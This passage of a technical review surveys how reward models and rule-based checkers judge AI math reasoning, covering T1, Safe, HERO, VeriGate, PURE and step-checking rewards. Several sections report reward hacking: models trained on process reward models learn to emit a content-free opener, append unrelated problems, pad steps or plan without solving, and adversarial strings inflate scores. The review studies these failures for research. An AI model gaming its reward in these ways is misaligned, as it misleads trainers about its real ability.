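In one published example, the problem is to find x when half of 3x − 9 equals x + 37. The solution doubles 37 to get 374 instead of 74, and so ends with x = 383. The generative verifier approves every step. The test program solves the original equation, compares the result with 383 and prints False.

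The program caught the error without checking the step that contained it. It works as an outcome check, computing the correct answer, 83, and accepting any solution that ends with it. It would have accepted a solution with the same false step if a later mistake had cancelled the error. A program of this kind would also accept the baker's flawed solution.

In another example, the filter rejected a correct solution. The problem defines an operation whose value for 9 and 2 is √27/√16, which the solution simplifies to 3√3/4. The test program compared the two and found them unequal. Kang and colleagues explain that symbolic expressions can differ in form even when they are equal. The program had also divided 27 by 16 as ordinary Python integers, which gives a decimal, so it was comparing a decimal with an exact root.

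A comparison with programs written by the larger teacher model, GPT-4o mini, suggests that missed errors are common too. Programs written by the one-billion-parameter model failed to reject 31% of the solutions that the teacher's programs rejected, and 13% of the solutions they did reject were accepted by the teacher's programs. The 31% measures missed rejections, because Kang and colleagues count a rejection as a positive result, although they interpret the figure as a sign of false rejections. When an eight-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, the 13% fell to 8%, but the rate of missed rejections stayed at 31%.

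The filter cannot restore a correct solution it has rejected. Kang and colleagues therefore suggest letting the verifier use the tool's output in its own reasoning instead, but the tool could then no longer reject a solution on its own.

### Where the filter helps and what it costs

With the Llama model and the PRM, the filter clearly improved accuracy in algebra, number theory, and counting and probability, but lowered it in geometry. It also improved accuracy on problems at difficulty levels 2 to 4 but lowered it at level 5, the hardest.

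Kang and colleagues report that the filter is less effective on such problems but don't explain why. One plausible reason is that a program that solves the problem again depends on how well the model understands it, and the model understands the hardest problems least. False rejections also do more harm on hard problems, because few of the 64 solutions are correct. Each subject and level contains only part of the 500 problems, so these differences are less certain than the overall gain.

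The most prominent claim about T1 is that it lets a one-billion-parameter Llama model outperform an eight-billion-parameter one. In that comparison, the small model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, which were then checked, while the large model wrote only one. If the solutions are of similar length, the small model used about eight times as much computation, even before checking. The result shows that extra computation can make up for a model's small size, but not that the small model is more efficient.

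A fairer comparison keeps the 64 solutions fixed and changes only the verifier. On MATH-500, a one-billion-parameter generative verifier with the filter outperformed an eight-billion-parameter one without it. The filter's benefit shrank as the verifier grew but did not disappear.

The filter's relative overhead depends on the verifier it is used with. An average solution takes 574 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), the generative verifier's critiques take 4,431, and the filter's test programs take 611. The filter therefore adds about 12% to the total when used with the generative verifier. A PRM writes no text, so adding the filter to it roughly doubles the total. At the same token budget, the PRM alone does better when the budget allows only a few solutions, and the PRM with the filter does better when it allows many.

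### Safe: proofs of individual steps

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, apply a formal tool to each step. A language model splits a solution into steps, and GPT-4o writes a statement in Lean 4 for each one, chosen so that a proof of the statement would support the step. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model with seven billion parameters, then makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, which Lean checks. Every step ends in one of four states:

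- It needs no verification, for example because it only repeats something.
- The translation into Lean failed.
- Lean accepted a proof.
- The translation succeeded, but the prover found no proof.

In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the step concludes that the original price was $36. The Lean statement assumes that the sale price is 14.40 and equals 0.4 times the original price, and the proof shows that the original price is 36. GPT-4o supplied the factor of 0.4, which Lean does not check.

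Liu and colleagues counted the states in solutions that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for 500 MATH training problems. The last column gives the share of steps that belong to solutions with the right final answer.

| State | Steps | Share of all steps | In solutions with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 25,017 | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Translated but not proved | 5,792 | 13.3% | 40.4% |
| Translation failed or no verification needed | 12,843 | 29.4% | – |

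Lean could therefore test about 71% of the steps (Liu and colleagues give 72.2%, which does not match their counts). But none of these states is a definite rejection. A missing proof may mean that the step is wrong, that the translation is wrong, or that the prover was not good enough. Safe would have to prove the negation of a translated step to establish that the step is false, and it does not attempt this.

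If Safe rejected every solution with an unproved step, the solutions it kept would be more reliable, but it would lose many with right answers. Among translated steps, the prover failed on about 14% of those in solutions with right answers and 24% of those in solutions with wrong answers. If failures were independent, only about 22% of right-answer solutions with ten translated steps would survive, along with 6% of wrong-answer ones. The loss would be smaller if failures clustered in the same solutions.

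Translation seems to be a large source of error here too. GPT-4o mini rated 18.6% of the translated statements as poor matches for their steps, though its ratings can be wrong.

Liu and colleagues therefore treat the states as noisy evidence. A small neural network takes the sequence of states for a solution and outputs a score between 0 and 1. About 2,000 solutions, labelled only by whether the final answer was right, were enough to train it. Safe combines this score with a PRM's score in a weighted product. A low score from either lowers the product, but a failed proof does not set it to zero, so the method does not guarantee that the PRM's false positives are rejected.

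### How much the proofs add

The experiments used five samples per problem from each of four models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-Math 7B and GPT-4o. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and CollegeMath. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500. The last row shows how often at least one of the five samples was right, which is the most any selection rule could achieve.

| Selection rule | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-Math | GPT-4o |
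|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 26.1% | 49.1% | 40.8% | 76.9% |
| Majority vote | 24.8% | 50.5% | 39.3% | 78.9% |
| Lean states only | 33.0% | 55.1% | 48.2% | 78.9% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM only | 34.7% | 58.1% | 49.7% | 79.8% |
| Safe (Lean states and a PRM) | 36.3% | 60.0% | 52.4% | 80.4% |
| At least one sample right | 48.9% | 70.8% | 62.6% | 87.8% |

The states alone, which contain none of the solution's text, did almost as well as the PRM. Safe outperformed the PRM by 0.6 to 2.7 points. Safe's lead over Math-Shepherd was at most one point on GSM8K, and the lead ranged from 0.4 to 3.0 points on CollegeMath. Safe had the best score in every test except CollegeMath with GPT-4o, where a reward model that scores whole solutions scored half a point higher.

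Combining any two verifiers might bring some gain, so Liu and colleagues also paired Math-Shepherd with ArmoRM, the whole-solution reward model that had beaten Safe in that one test. On MATH-500, this pair scored 35.6%, 59.6%, 50.1% and 79.8%, in the order of the table. Safe's lead over it was 2.3 points for DeepSeek-Math but 0.4 to 0.7 for the other three models. Adding a second learned model instead of the proofs could therefore have produced much of the same gain. Liu and colleagues also used MATH-500 itself to compare ways of combining the scores, and choosing the best one may have slightly inflated Safe's results.

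Each step in the count above took about one translation attempt and seven proof attempts on average. Liu and colleagues estimate that Safe needs four to eight times as many model calls as a PRM. They tested whether using the extra computation to draw more samples would work as well. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, checking five samples more thoroughly was the better use of computation. For the weaker Llama 3, drawing more samples and ranking them with a reward model that needs less computation remained competitive.

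### What a best-of-N gain can show

Best-of-N accuracy depends on the model that writes the solutions as well as on the verifier. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) separates it into two factors: coverage, here the share of problems for which at least one sample is right, and conditional selection accuracy, the chance of submitting a right sample when there is one. (In the rest of this discussion, coverage keeps its usual meaning of the share of steps a checker can test.)

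Safe scored 60.0% with Llama 3.1 and 80.4% with GPT-4o. Dividing by the last row of the table gives conditional selection accuracies of about 85% and 92%. Choosing at random among the five samples would give about 69% and 88%. The second figure is high because most of GPT-4o's samples are right, so GPT-4o's higher score is weak evidence of how well Safe judges that model's solutions.

Comparing two verifiers on the same samples removes this problem, so T1's 5.8-point gain over the PRM is informative. The gain shows that the filter improves the choice of answers, but not that the chosen solutions contain fewer wrong steps.

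Zhang and colleagues found that reward models that are better at choosing among solutions are not always better at locating errors. They had several reward models choose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks, and tested how well the same models located errors on ProcessBench.

| Verifier | Average best-of-8 accuracy | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.2% | – |
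| PRM trained on sampled continuations | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| PRM trained on human labels (PRM800K) | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6% | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which scores whole solutions | 68.9% | 38.9 |

The PRM trained on human labels had a higher F1 than the one trained on continuations but was slightly worse at choosing answers. The 72-billion-parameter model chose answers better than the smaller Qwen PRM, although its F1 was barely half as high. Its size may explain some of its success, but the comparison shows that a verifier can choose answers well without being good at locating errors.

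One reason is that models often reach right answers through flawed steps, especially on harder problems. A PRM that correctly gives such a solution a low score may choose one with a wrong answer instead, which lowers its best-of-N score, while a PRM that overlooks the flaw is not penalized. On ProcessBench solutions with right answers and flawed steps, Math-Shepherd found the error in only 14% of cases on average, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM found it in 58%.

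Some PRMs also seem to evaluate mainly the answer. When a system ranks solutions by the minimum or product of their step scores, the lowest-scoring step largely determines the ranking. Zhang and colleagues found that for four PRMs, including Math-Shepherd, the lowest-scoring step in more than 40% of solutions was the final one, which usually just states the answer.

This objection applies to both combined systems. T1's test programs may compare only final answers, and Safe's network learned to predict correct answers from patterns of proof states. Their best-of-N gains are good evidence that adding a tool helps select answers, but they only weakly support the claim that it removes false positives among steps.

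Judging the reasoning in the selected solutions would address this. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes such a check for AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If at most 32 of a model's 1,024 solutions to a problem had the right answer, GPT-5 compared the reasoning in those solutions with human-written solutions, and only those it judged valid were kept. This precaution makes sense because random guessing would produce the right answer about once in 1,024 attempts. The same check could show whether the tools in T1 and Safe improve the steps or only the answers.

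### Harder problems and stronger models

GSM8K and MATH-500 are old benchmarks that are easy for current frontier models. Even in Zhang and colleagues' tests from January 2025, a majority vote over eight samples from a seven-billion-parameter model scored 96.7% on GSM8K and 87.1% on MATH. At least one sample was right on 98.1% and 92.0% of problems, respectively, so a perfect verifier could have improved on the majority vote by only 1.4 points on GSM8K and 4.9 on MATH.

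T1 and Safe used solutions written by models from 2024, and a checker may help less with models that rarely miscalculate. Safe's gain over Math-Shepherd on MATH-500 was smallest with GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, both in absolute terms and as a share of the possible improvement (about 8%, compared with 21% for DeepSeek-Math).

*Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on harder material, with questions from biology and chemistry. Its PRM scores steps that call scientific software or search the web, but does not rerun the tools when it judges a solution. On three benchmarks, using the PRM to choose among solutions by Qwen3-VL-8B scored 1.5 to 2.1 points higher than a majority vote over eight samples. The PRM was trained partly on tool results, but the experiment did not test a rule-based veto.

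In the same work, running tools made checking more accurate but much slower. On steps involving molecular tools, a language model without tool access judged 51% correctly, and running the code raised this to 86%. Running the code took an average of 283 seconds per query, mostly because of calls to external databases. Sci-PRM reached 76% without running anything and took less than one second. Checks that are quick for arithmetic can therefore be too slow to apply to every sampled solution in other fields.

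## Reinforcement learning with rule-based and learned rewards together

Unlike best-of-N selection, reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the solutions, so the model can learn to exploit the PRM's errors. Developers have tried several ways of combining the PRM with a rule to prevent this.

### A PRM as the only reward

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 2024 AIME problems, using a PRM as the only source of reward. In one run, the reward was the score Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B gave the last step. It rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%.

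To find out what the PRM was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions to the 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained model's solutions, 0.641 for the trained model's, and 0.472 for the trained model's after rewording. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. It normally has little effect, and in a separate test with a larger Skywork PRM it lowered scores by only 0.02 on average.

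The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but it may not reflect better reasoning. The model still got almost every answer wrong, and this part of the gain could come from flawed arguments that the PRM scores highly in any wording.

In another run, the reward was the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which scored well because this PRM checks for wrong steps and the sentence contains none.

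The same PRM had resisted a more direct attack, but this did not protect it in training. In that attack, Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, the longest string raised the small Skywork PRM's average score from 0.305 to 0.924 but lowered the Qwen PRM's from 0.287 to 0.245.

An arithmetic step checker that passes steps without equations by default would not have prevented this collapse, but an answer check would have, because the sentence gives no answer.

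Agrawal and colleagues also trained the same small model on MATH with a PRM as the only reward, which was the product of each solution's step scores from the Qwen PRM. The trained model scored 31.16% on GSM8K. Gupta and Joshi list this result as a fall from 71.11% to 31.16%, but the 71.11% came from a separate model that Agrawal and colleagues trained with an answer check. The comparison shows that the PRM was a much worse reward than the answer check, but it doesn't show how far accuracy fell during training.

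This failure also depended on the setting:

- With a seven-billion-parameter model, the two rewards led to almost the same GSM8K score, 92.00% with the PRM and 92.33% with the answer check.
- With Math-Shepherd as the PRM, the model scored 36.2% on MATH-500, compared with 14.2% with the Qwen PRM, although the Qwen PRM is far better at locating errors on ProcessBench.
- When Agrawal and colleagues trained the small model only on 2,969 MATH problems that it had consistently failed, the PRM was the better reward. The GSM8K score was 64.5% with the PRM and 49.4% with the answer check, which gives almost no signal on such problems.

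### HERO: learned scores within limits set by the rule

The method of Tao and colleagues, called HERO, uses an answer check to divide the sampled solutions to a problem into accepted and rejected ones. A reward model then scores each whole response, and HERO rescales the scores separately within each group. For a response with score r, the reward is

−α + 2α(r − min)/(max − min) if the answer check rejects it, and

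1 − β + 2β(r − min)/(max − min) if the answer check accepts it.

Here min and max are the lowest and highest scores in the response's group. Rejected responses get rewards between −α and α, and accepted ones between 1 − β and 1 + β. If α + β is less than 1, every accepted response gets a higher reward than every rejected one.

Suppose a model writes four solutions to the baker's problem, whose correct answer is 12. Solution B is the one from the introduction in which two errors cancel. The learned scores are invented, and α and β are both 0.1. The last three columns show the GRPO advantages under different rewards.

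| Solution | Answer | Learned score | HERO reward | Learned score only | Answer check only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct throughout | 12 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | +1 | +0.78 |
| B: two errors cancel | 12 | 7 | 1.1 | +1.07 | +1 | +1.18 |
| C: forgets the neighbour | 18 | 6 | 0.1 | +0.53 | −1 | −0.78 |
| D: starts from 42 rolls | 6 | 2 | −0.1 | −1.60 | −1 | −1.18 |

Training on the learned score alone would make the wrong solution C more likely and leave the probability of the correct solution A unchanged. HERO corrects this but gives the largest advantage to B, because the answer check accepts B and the reward model happens to score it higher than A.

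When every solution to a problem fails the answer check, the reward model still ranks them, and keeping its scores in a narrow band offers little protection. If training divides by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, two solutions with rewards of −0.1 and 0.1 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as with rewards of 0 and 1. The reward model can therefore determine the whole update on the hardest problems.

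HERO also multiplies the rewards for each problem by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the reward model's scores vary more. Because the weight is the same for all solutions to a problem, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation would cancel it. The weight can have an effect only if training skips that division or applies the weight afterwards.

Tao and colleagues designed HERO for problems whose answers are hard for a program to compare. They tested verifiers on 750 responses to 250 such problems. The Math-Verify library accepted 38.6% of the correct responses and 1.6% of the wrong ones. The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 91.7% of the correct responses and 46.4% of the wrong ones at its most lenient threshold, and 62.4% and 18.1% at its strictest. El Mansouri and colleagues had measured a false-positive rate of 2.0% for the same model, but they used grade-school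 solutions with altered numbers, which were probably much easier to reject.

Training with both signals worked better than training with either alone. On hard-to-verify test problems, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 54.6 when trained with the reward model alone, 57.1 with the answer check alone and 66.3 with HERO, which combines the two. However, simply mixing the two rewards tended to make training unstable.

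HERO does not fully correct the answer check's false negatives, because a correct answer that the check rejects still gets a lower reward than any accepted answer. The reward model helps most when no sampled solution passes the check.

### VeriGate: the PRM only when every solution fails

VeriGate, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, uses ordinary GRPO with an answer check whenever some solutions to a problem pass and others fail. It does not use the PRM in these cases or when every solution passes. For the four solutions above, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the flawed solution B gets as much credit as A.

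The PRM supplies the reward when every sampled solution fails. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight samples fail about 66% of the time. Ordinary GRPO is slow to reduce the number of such problems. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, one pass through the MATH training set lowered the share of problems with no rewarded sample from 45.6% to 39.9%.

VeriGate then gives each step its own advantage. It adds the step's PRM score to the scores of all later steps in the same solution,

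c = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ,

where r₁ is the score of the step itself and rₙ that of the last step. The advantage is c minus the mean of all such sums across the sampled solutions, divided by their standard deviation. Suppose the model had written only solutions C and D, with these invented PRM scores:

| Step | PRM score | Sum c | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: 6 × 8 = 48 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.07 |
| C2: 48 − 30 = 18 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.53 |
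| D1: 6 × 8 = 42 | 0.2 | 2.0 | +1.24 |
| D2: 30 + 6 = 36 | 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.91 |
| D3: 42 − 36 = 6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.55 |

The false multiplication in D1 has the lowest PRM score but gets the largest advantage, because two steps with high scores follow it. An arithmetic checker could have prevented it from getting credit. The sums also favour longer solutions, since each extra step with a positive score raises the sums of all the steps before it.

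Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if all the sums for a problem shift by the same amount or grow by the same factor. This rules out one form of reward hacking, but not padding a single solution, which changes its sums relative to the others. They argue that summing smooths out noise in the PRM's scores, and a version of VeriGate without summing scored lower.

The table shows mean accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

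| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| PRM only, one score per solution | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| One PRM score per solution, but only when all fail | 26.7% | – |
| PRM only, with a sum for each step | 21.7% | – |
| VeriGate without summing | 25.3% | – |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

VeriGate improved on the answer check by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. The paper reports these gains as about 20% and 12%, averaging the relative change on each benchmark. Most of the small model's gain came from the AMC competition set, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. The average gain on the other five benchmarks was 1.1 points. Dr. GRPO, a modified version of GRPO that uses only the answer check, reached 26.6%, about one point below VeriGate.

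The gate, which restricts the PRM to problems where every solution failed, had a much larger effect. It raised the small model's average from 10.0% to 26.7%, even with a single PRM score per solution.

There is also some evidence that VeriGate reduces exploitation of the PRM. Agrawal and colleagues scored solutions from two trained models with both the Qwen PRM, which had supplied the rewards, and Math-Shepherd, which had not. The model trained on the PRM alone averaged 0.51 with the Qwen PRM but 0.03 with Math-Shepherd. The VeriGate model averaged 0.20 with the Qwen PRM and 0.14 with Math-Shepherd. Both models had nearly the same answer-check reward, below 0.02, so the PRM-only model's higher Qwen scores did not reflect more correct answers.

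### PURE: the lowest step score plus the answer check

Reinforcement learning usually values a step by adding its reward to the rewards of later steps. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, identify this as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. In one of their examples, a wrong solution has three steps of general planning followed by six steps of actual work. The PRM scored the planning highly and gave negative scores to the wrong steps. Summing the rewards gave the first planning step a value of 2.54 and the first wrong step a value of −1.07. Training on such values makes planning more likely and attempts at a solution less likely, and the model eventually learned to plan without solving anything.

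Their method, PURE, values a step by the lowest score from that step onwards. If step w has the lowest score in the solution, every step up to w has that score as its value, and every step after w has a value of zero. In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation that multiplies each score rᵢ by the weight

exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

and then sums as usual. The weights favour low scores, and the result approaches the exact minimum as T approaches zero. With T = 1, all nine steps in the example have negative values, and the lowest, −0.32, belongs to the first wrong step.

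PURE can also add an answer check. It takes each solution's answer reward, subtracts the average answer reward of the other solutions to the problem, and adds the result to the value of every step in that solution. The table applies this to the four solutions to the baker problem, using invented minimum scores that can be negative. It uses the exact minimum and leaves out a baseline that PURE subtracts from the PRM part. This baseline is small when solutions are much shorter than the maximum length.

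| Solution | Answer part | Lowest step score | Total for steps up to the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct throughout | +0.67 | 0.7 | +1.37 |
| B: two errors cancel | +0.67 | −0.2 | +0.47 |
| C: forgets the neighbour | −0.67 | −0.6 | −1.27 |
| D: starts from 42 rolls | −0.67 | −0.5 | −1.17 |

Here the PRM lowers the credit for B because of a bad step, but B still gets positive credit. Neither signal can prevent positive credit on its own. If the PRM mistakenly gave every step of C a score of at least 0.9, C would get a total of at least 0.23 despite its wrong answer.

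In a blog post, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of PURE using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a PRM trained on PRM800K. The AMC set has 40 questions, and the last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | AMC | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Answer check only | 48.3% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
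| PRM only | 49.3% | 60.0% | 45.4% |
| Both | 53.3% | 82.5% | 46.0% |

Combining rule-based and learned rewards gives a clearly higher average score, but almost all of the lead comes from nine AMC questions. The three versions score within a point of each other on the other benchmarks.

The answer check had a clearer effect on stability. The PRM-only result appears to come from a checkpoint saved before reward hacking began, so a developer would have to stop training in time to match it. Adding only a tenth of the answer-check rewards kept training stable for 500 steps.

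The answer check also caused a collapse. Cheng and colleagues found that some long, highly repetitive solutions passed it, and that rewarding them could ruin the model within five updates.

PURE, like HERO and VeriGate, uses a rule that checks only the final answer, so solution B passes all three checks. A veto based on the steps could remove all of its credit if the checker could test one of the false steps.

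### Evidence against a strict veto

A learned step verifier can be a better reward than an answer check. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model judge each solution 16 times and labeled each step with the majority verdict. They trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM on these labels, which required no answer key. The PRM outputs an explained judgment of each step, then a yes or no on the whole solution, and that yes or no served as the reward.

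Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this reward and compared it with a model rewarded by an answer check. With one answer per problem, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 47.4% with the PRM and 43.9% with the answer check. The PRM also led when accuracy was averaged over 16 answers per problem, 45.2% to 41.4%, so its lead did not depend on a few lucky answers.

The experiment did not test the PRM and the answer check together, so it does not show that letting the answer check veto the PRM would have hurt performance. The PRM may have done better because it denied credit to right answers with flawed steps, and a veto would not have changed that. The PRM's training labels also came from a model much larger than the one being trained.

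The PRM reward depended on a simple deterministic format check, which gave a solution no reward unless it had exactly one marked answer, exactly one boxed expression and no text after the answer. Without this check, models learned to append an unrelated problem that they could solve. The PRM scored the appended problem and gave full reward, while accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero.

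Rewarding individual steps created further exploits. When part of the reward was the share of steps judged correct, the model split simple calculations into many steps, and one solution grew from 19 steps to 39. When a different formula divided the step rewards by the number of steps, the model learned to put its whole solution into one step. A checker that checks each equation would pass most of the extra steps, since splitting a correct calculation produces more correct equations.

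Another objection to strict vetoes comes from training without an answer key, where a model samples many solutions to a problem and those that match the most common answer earn the reward. Gupta and Joshi cite *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used a tool-based verifier to improve the vote. Only 25% to 39% of the answers the verifier accepted were right, but giving them extra weight still beat an ordinary majority vote for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the rejected answers made results worse.

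Suppose, for example, that nine solutions end in the right answer, 12, and seven end in the wrong answer, 18. The verifier accepts one of the nine and two of the seven, a precision of 33%. If only accepted solutions vote, 18 wins by two to one. If accepted solutions count double, 12 wins by ten to nine, because the solutions the verifier rejects still count. A weak verifier can still influence a close vote under this scheme.

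Strict gates can work when the verifier is more precise. Gupta and Joshi also describe a system that rewards the majority answer only if it can prove that answer in Lean. The system's precision was 84.5%, and one model trained with it averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with the true answers. Both experiments used verifiers to choose the training answers rather than to veto a PRM's approvals, but they suggest that a checker with frequent errors should influence a reward instead of blocking it.

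### Why exploitable false positives do more harm

Some models can tolerate many random errors in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached without the reversals. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

Exploitable false positives are more dangerous because they become more common during training. In controlled tests by Egashira and colleagues, a verifier that wrongly accepted solutions containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a verifier that wrongly accepted solutions starting with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

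The model did not exploit a false positive that occurred only half the time. If a model already earns the reward on 80% of problems by solving them, it would gain from a phrase that always earns the reward but lose from one that works half the time. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage in these tests depended on this difference in reward and on how often the model used the phrase at the start. A checker could therefore help even if it catches only some instances of a PRM error, as long as the error then earns less reward on average than solving the problem.

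Using a perfect verifier only occasionally was less effective. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one on every tenth training step, models that would have levelled off kept improving, but more slowly. Preventing a collapse required the perfect verifier on every second step, and even then the model still produced the phrase. PURE needed only a tenth of the answer-check rewards, possibly because its PRM errors were harder to exploit.

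Random false positives also seem to do slightly more harm than random false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report a test on code by Rad and colleagues, with J (1 minus the sum of the two error rates) fixed at 0.3. Models scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, 14.6 when most were false positives, and 20.8 without errors. All the errors were random, so the test does not compare them with exploitable ones.

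Part of the difference may come from GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time. One verifier accepts 40% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and another accepts 90% and 60%. Both have a J of 0.3, but the second verifier's rewards vary more, so its average advantage gap between right and wrong solutions is 0.63, compared with 0.82 for the first. On problems that the model usually solves, the second verifier can have the larger gap.

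### Small Qwen models and few repeated runs

Most of this evidence comes from the Qwen family of models. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that train a model with imperfect rewards, and 44 of them use Qwen. The models in these studies rarely exceed 32 billion parameters. The main results for HERO, VeriGate, PURE and ScalePRM all come from Qwen models with at most seven billion parameters, although Tao and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter model called OctoThinker.

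PURE and ScalePRM both used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that this model had already seen much of MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word or nearly so, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In one experiment, random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Rahman and colleagues found no improvement from random rewards in a similar control, which makes their result more credible. For PURE, comparisons between rewards are more informative than the total gain over the untrained model.

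Repeated runs matter because the same reward can succeed in one run and fail in another. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language-model judge supplied the reward for MATH problems. Training collapsed, mostly into empty answers, in five of ten runs that differed only in random seed. At that rate, a single run would show no collapse half the time, and three runs would all show none one time in eight. Agrawal and colleagues report one score for each reward and benchmark, with no spread across seeds, so it is unclear how often the GSM8K collapse would recur.

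## Reinforcement learning with rule-based checks of the steps alone

HERO, VeriGate and PURE pair a learned scorer with a rule that checks only the final answer. Several studies from 2026 replace the learned scorer with a program that checks the steps. Their results show what deterministic step checks can achieve without a PRM, although all the training methods also use a separate reward for a correct answer.

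### Risk-of-bias ratings in medical reviews

The Verifiable Process Reward Models (VPRMs) in *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) are, despite their name, rule-based step checkers and not trained models.

They tested it on a task from medicine. Researchers who combine the results of many clinical trials first rate each trial's risk of bias, meaning the risk that its design or conduct distorted its results. Published guidelines list the questions to answer for each source of bias, and fixed rules turn the answers into a rating. For bias in how a trial assigned patients to groups, the rules apply in this order:

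1. If the paper does not report the method of assignment, the risk is moderate.
2. If the method was not truly random, the risk is high.
3. If someone could have predicted the sequence, the risk is moderate.
4. If the groups probably differed at the start, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.

The model reads the full text of a trial paper. For each question, it writes the question's fixed name, some reasoning, and one of the permitted labels, such as "random" or "non_random". It then gives the final rating. A program extracts the names and labels and compares them with a reference. The reward is

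R = Σ (wₙ × name match + wₗ × label match) + reward for the final rating,

where the sum runs over the steps and wₙ and wₗ are preset weights.

Suppose a trial used a random but predictable sequence, so the right rating is moderate. A model that misses the description and answers "not reported" also reaches that rating. An outcome check gives this response full credit, while a VPRM withholds the credit for the wrong label. But a VPRM adds the rewards together, so the response still earns credit for the right rating, and the false positive is rewarded less rather than not at all.

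The program's comparison is deterministic, but it relies on reference labels written by a language model. Rules can be used to turn labels into a rating, but not to determine from a paper whether a sequence was predictable. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the reference labels after being given the correct rating. Two students checked 20 cases, with three or four labels each, and judged 96.7% of the labels correct. The program also ignores the reasoning between the name and the label, so a VPRM in effect checks only the answer at each step, and a correct label with a bad justification passes.

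The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 values for the three ratings, on three test sets. All rows use Qwen2.5-7B, and the trained versions use GRPO.

| Reward in training | CochraneForest | RoBBR Cochrane | RoBBR Non-Cochrane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 31.6 | 34.1 | 34.5 |
| Final rating only | 70.2 | 58.0 | 45.1 |
| Final rating and step checks | 76.7 | 58.5 | 47.2 |

VPRMs scored 6.5 points higher than outcome rewards on CochraneForest, a relative gain of about 9%. This result is the basis for the headline claim that they score 6.5% higher. The gains on the other two sets were only 0.5 and 2.1 points. The method may have done best on CochraneForest because most of the training examples came from an extended version of it.

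The other claim, of up to 20% higher F1 than leading models, does not exactly match any single comparison. On CochraneForest, the VPRM-trained model beat the best untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B, by 26.9 points (54% in relative terms). The closest match is the VPRM-trained model's 20.6-point (37%) lead over a model trained with a language model judging the steps.

That judge is the nearest thing in the study to a PRM. A model trained with the answer reward plus this judge scored 56.1, and one trained with the answer reward plus MedPRM, a PRM for medical reasoning, scored 53.4. Both scored well below the 70.2 that the answer reward achieved alone, even though the paper's text describes the learned scorers as an improvement on it. The rule-based check did help, but the VPRM also had better information, because its reference labels were written with knowledge of the correct rating. A language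 model with the same labels might have done as well.

With the step checks alone, and no reward for the final rating, the model reached an F1 of 35.3 on CochraneForest, not far above the untrained model's 31.6. This is surprising because correct labels determine the rating. The model must have failed either to learn the labels or to apply the rules to them. Pronesti and colleagues prove that training on their reward favours correct chains, but the proof assumes that correct chains receive higher rewards on average. For a pass-or-fail reward, this assumption is equivalent to J being positive.

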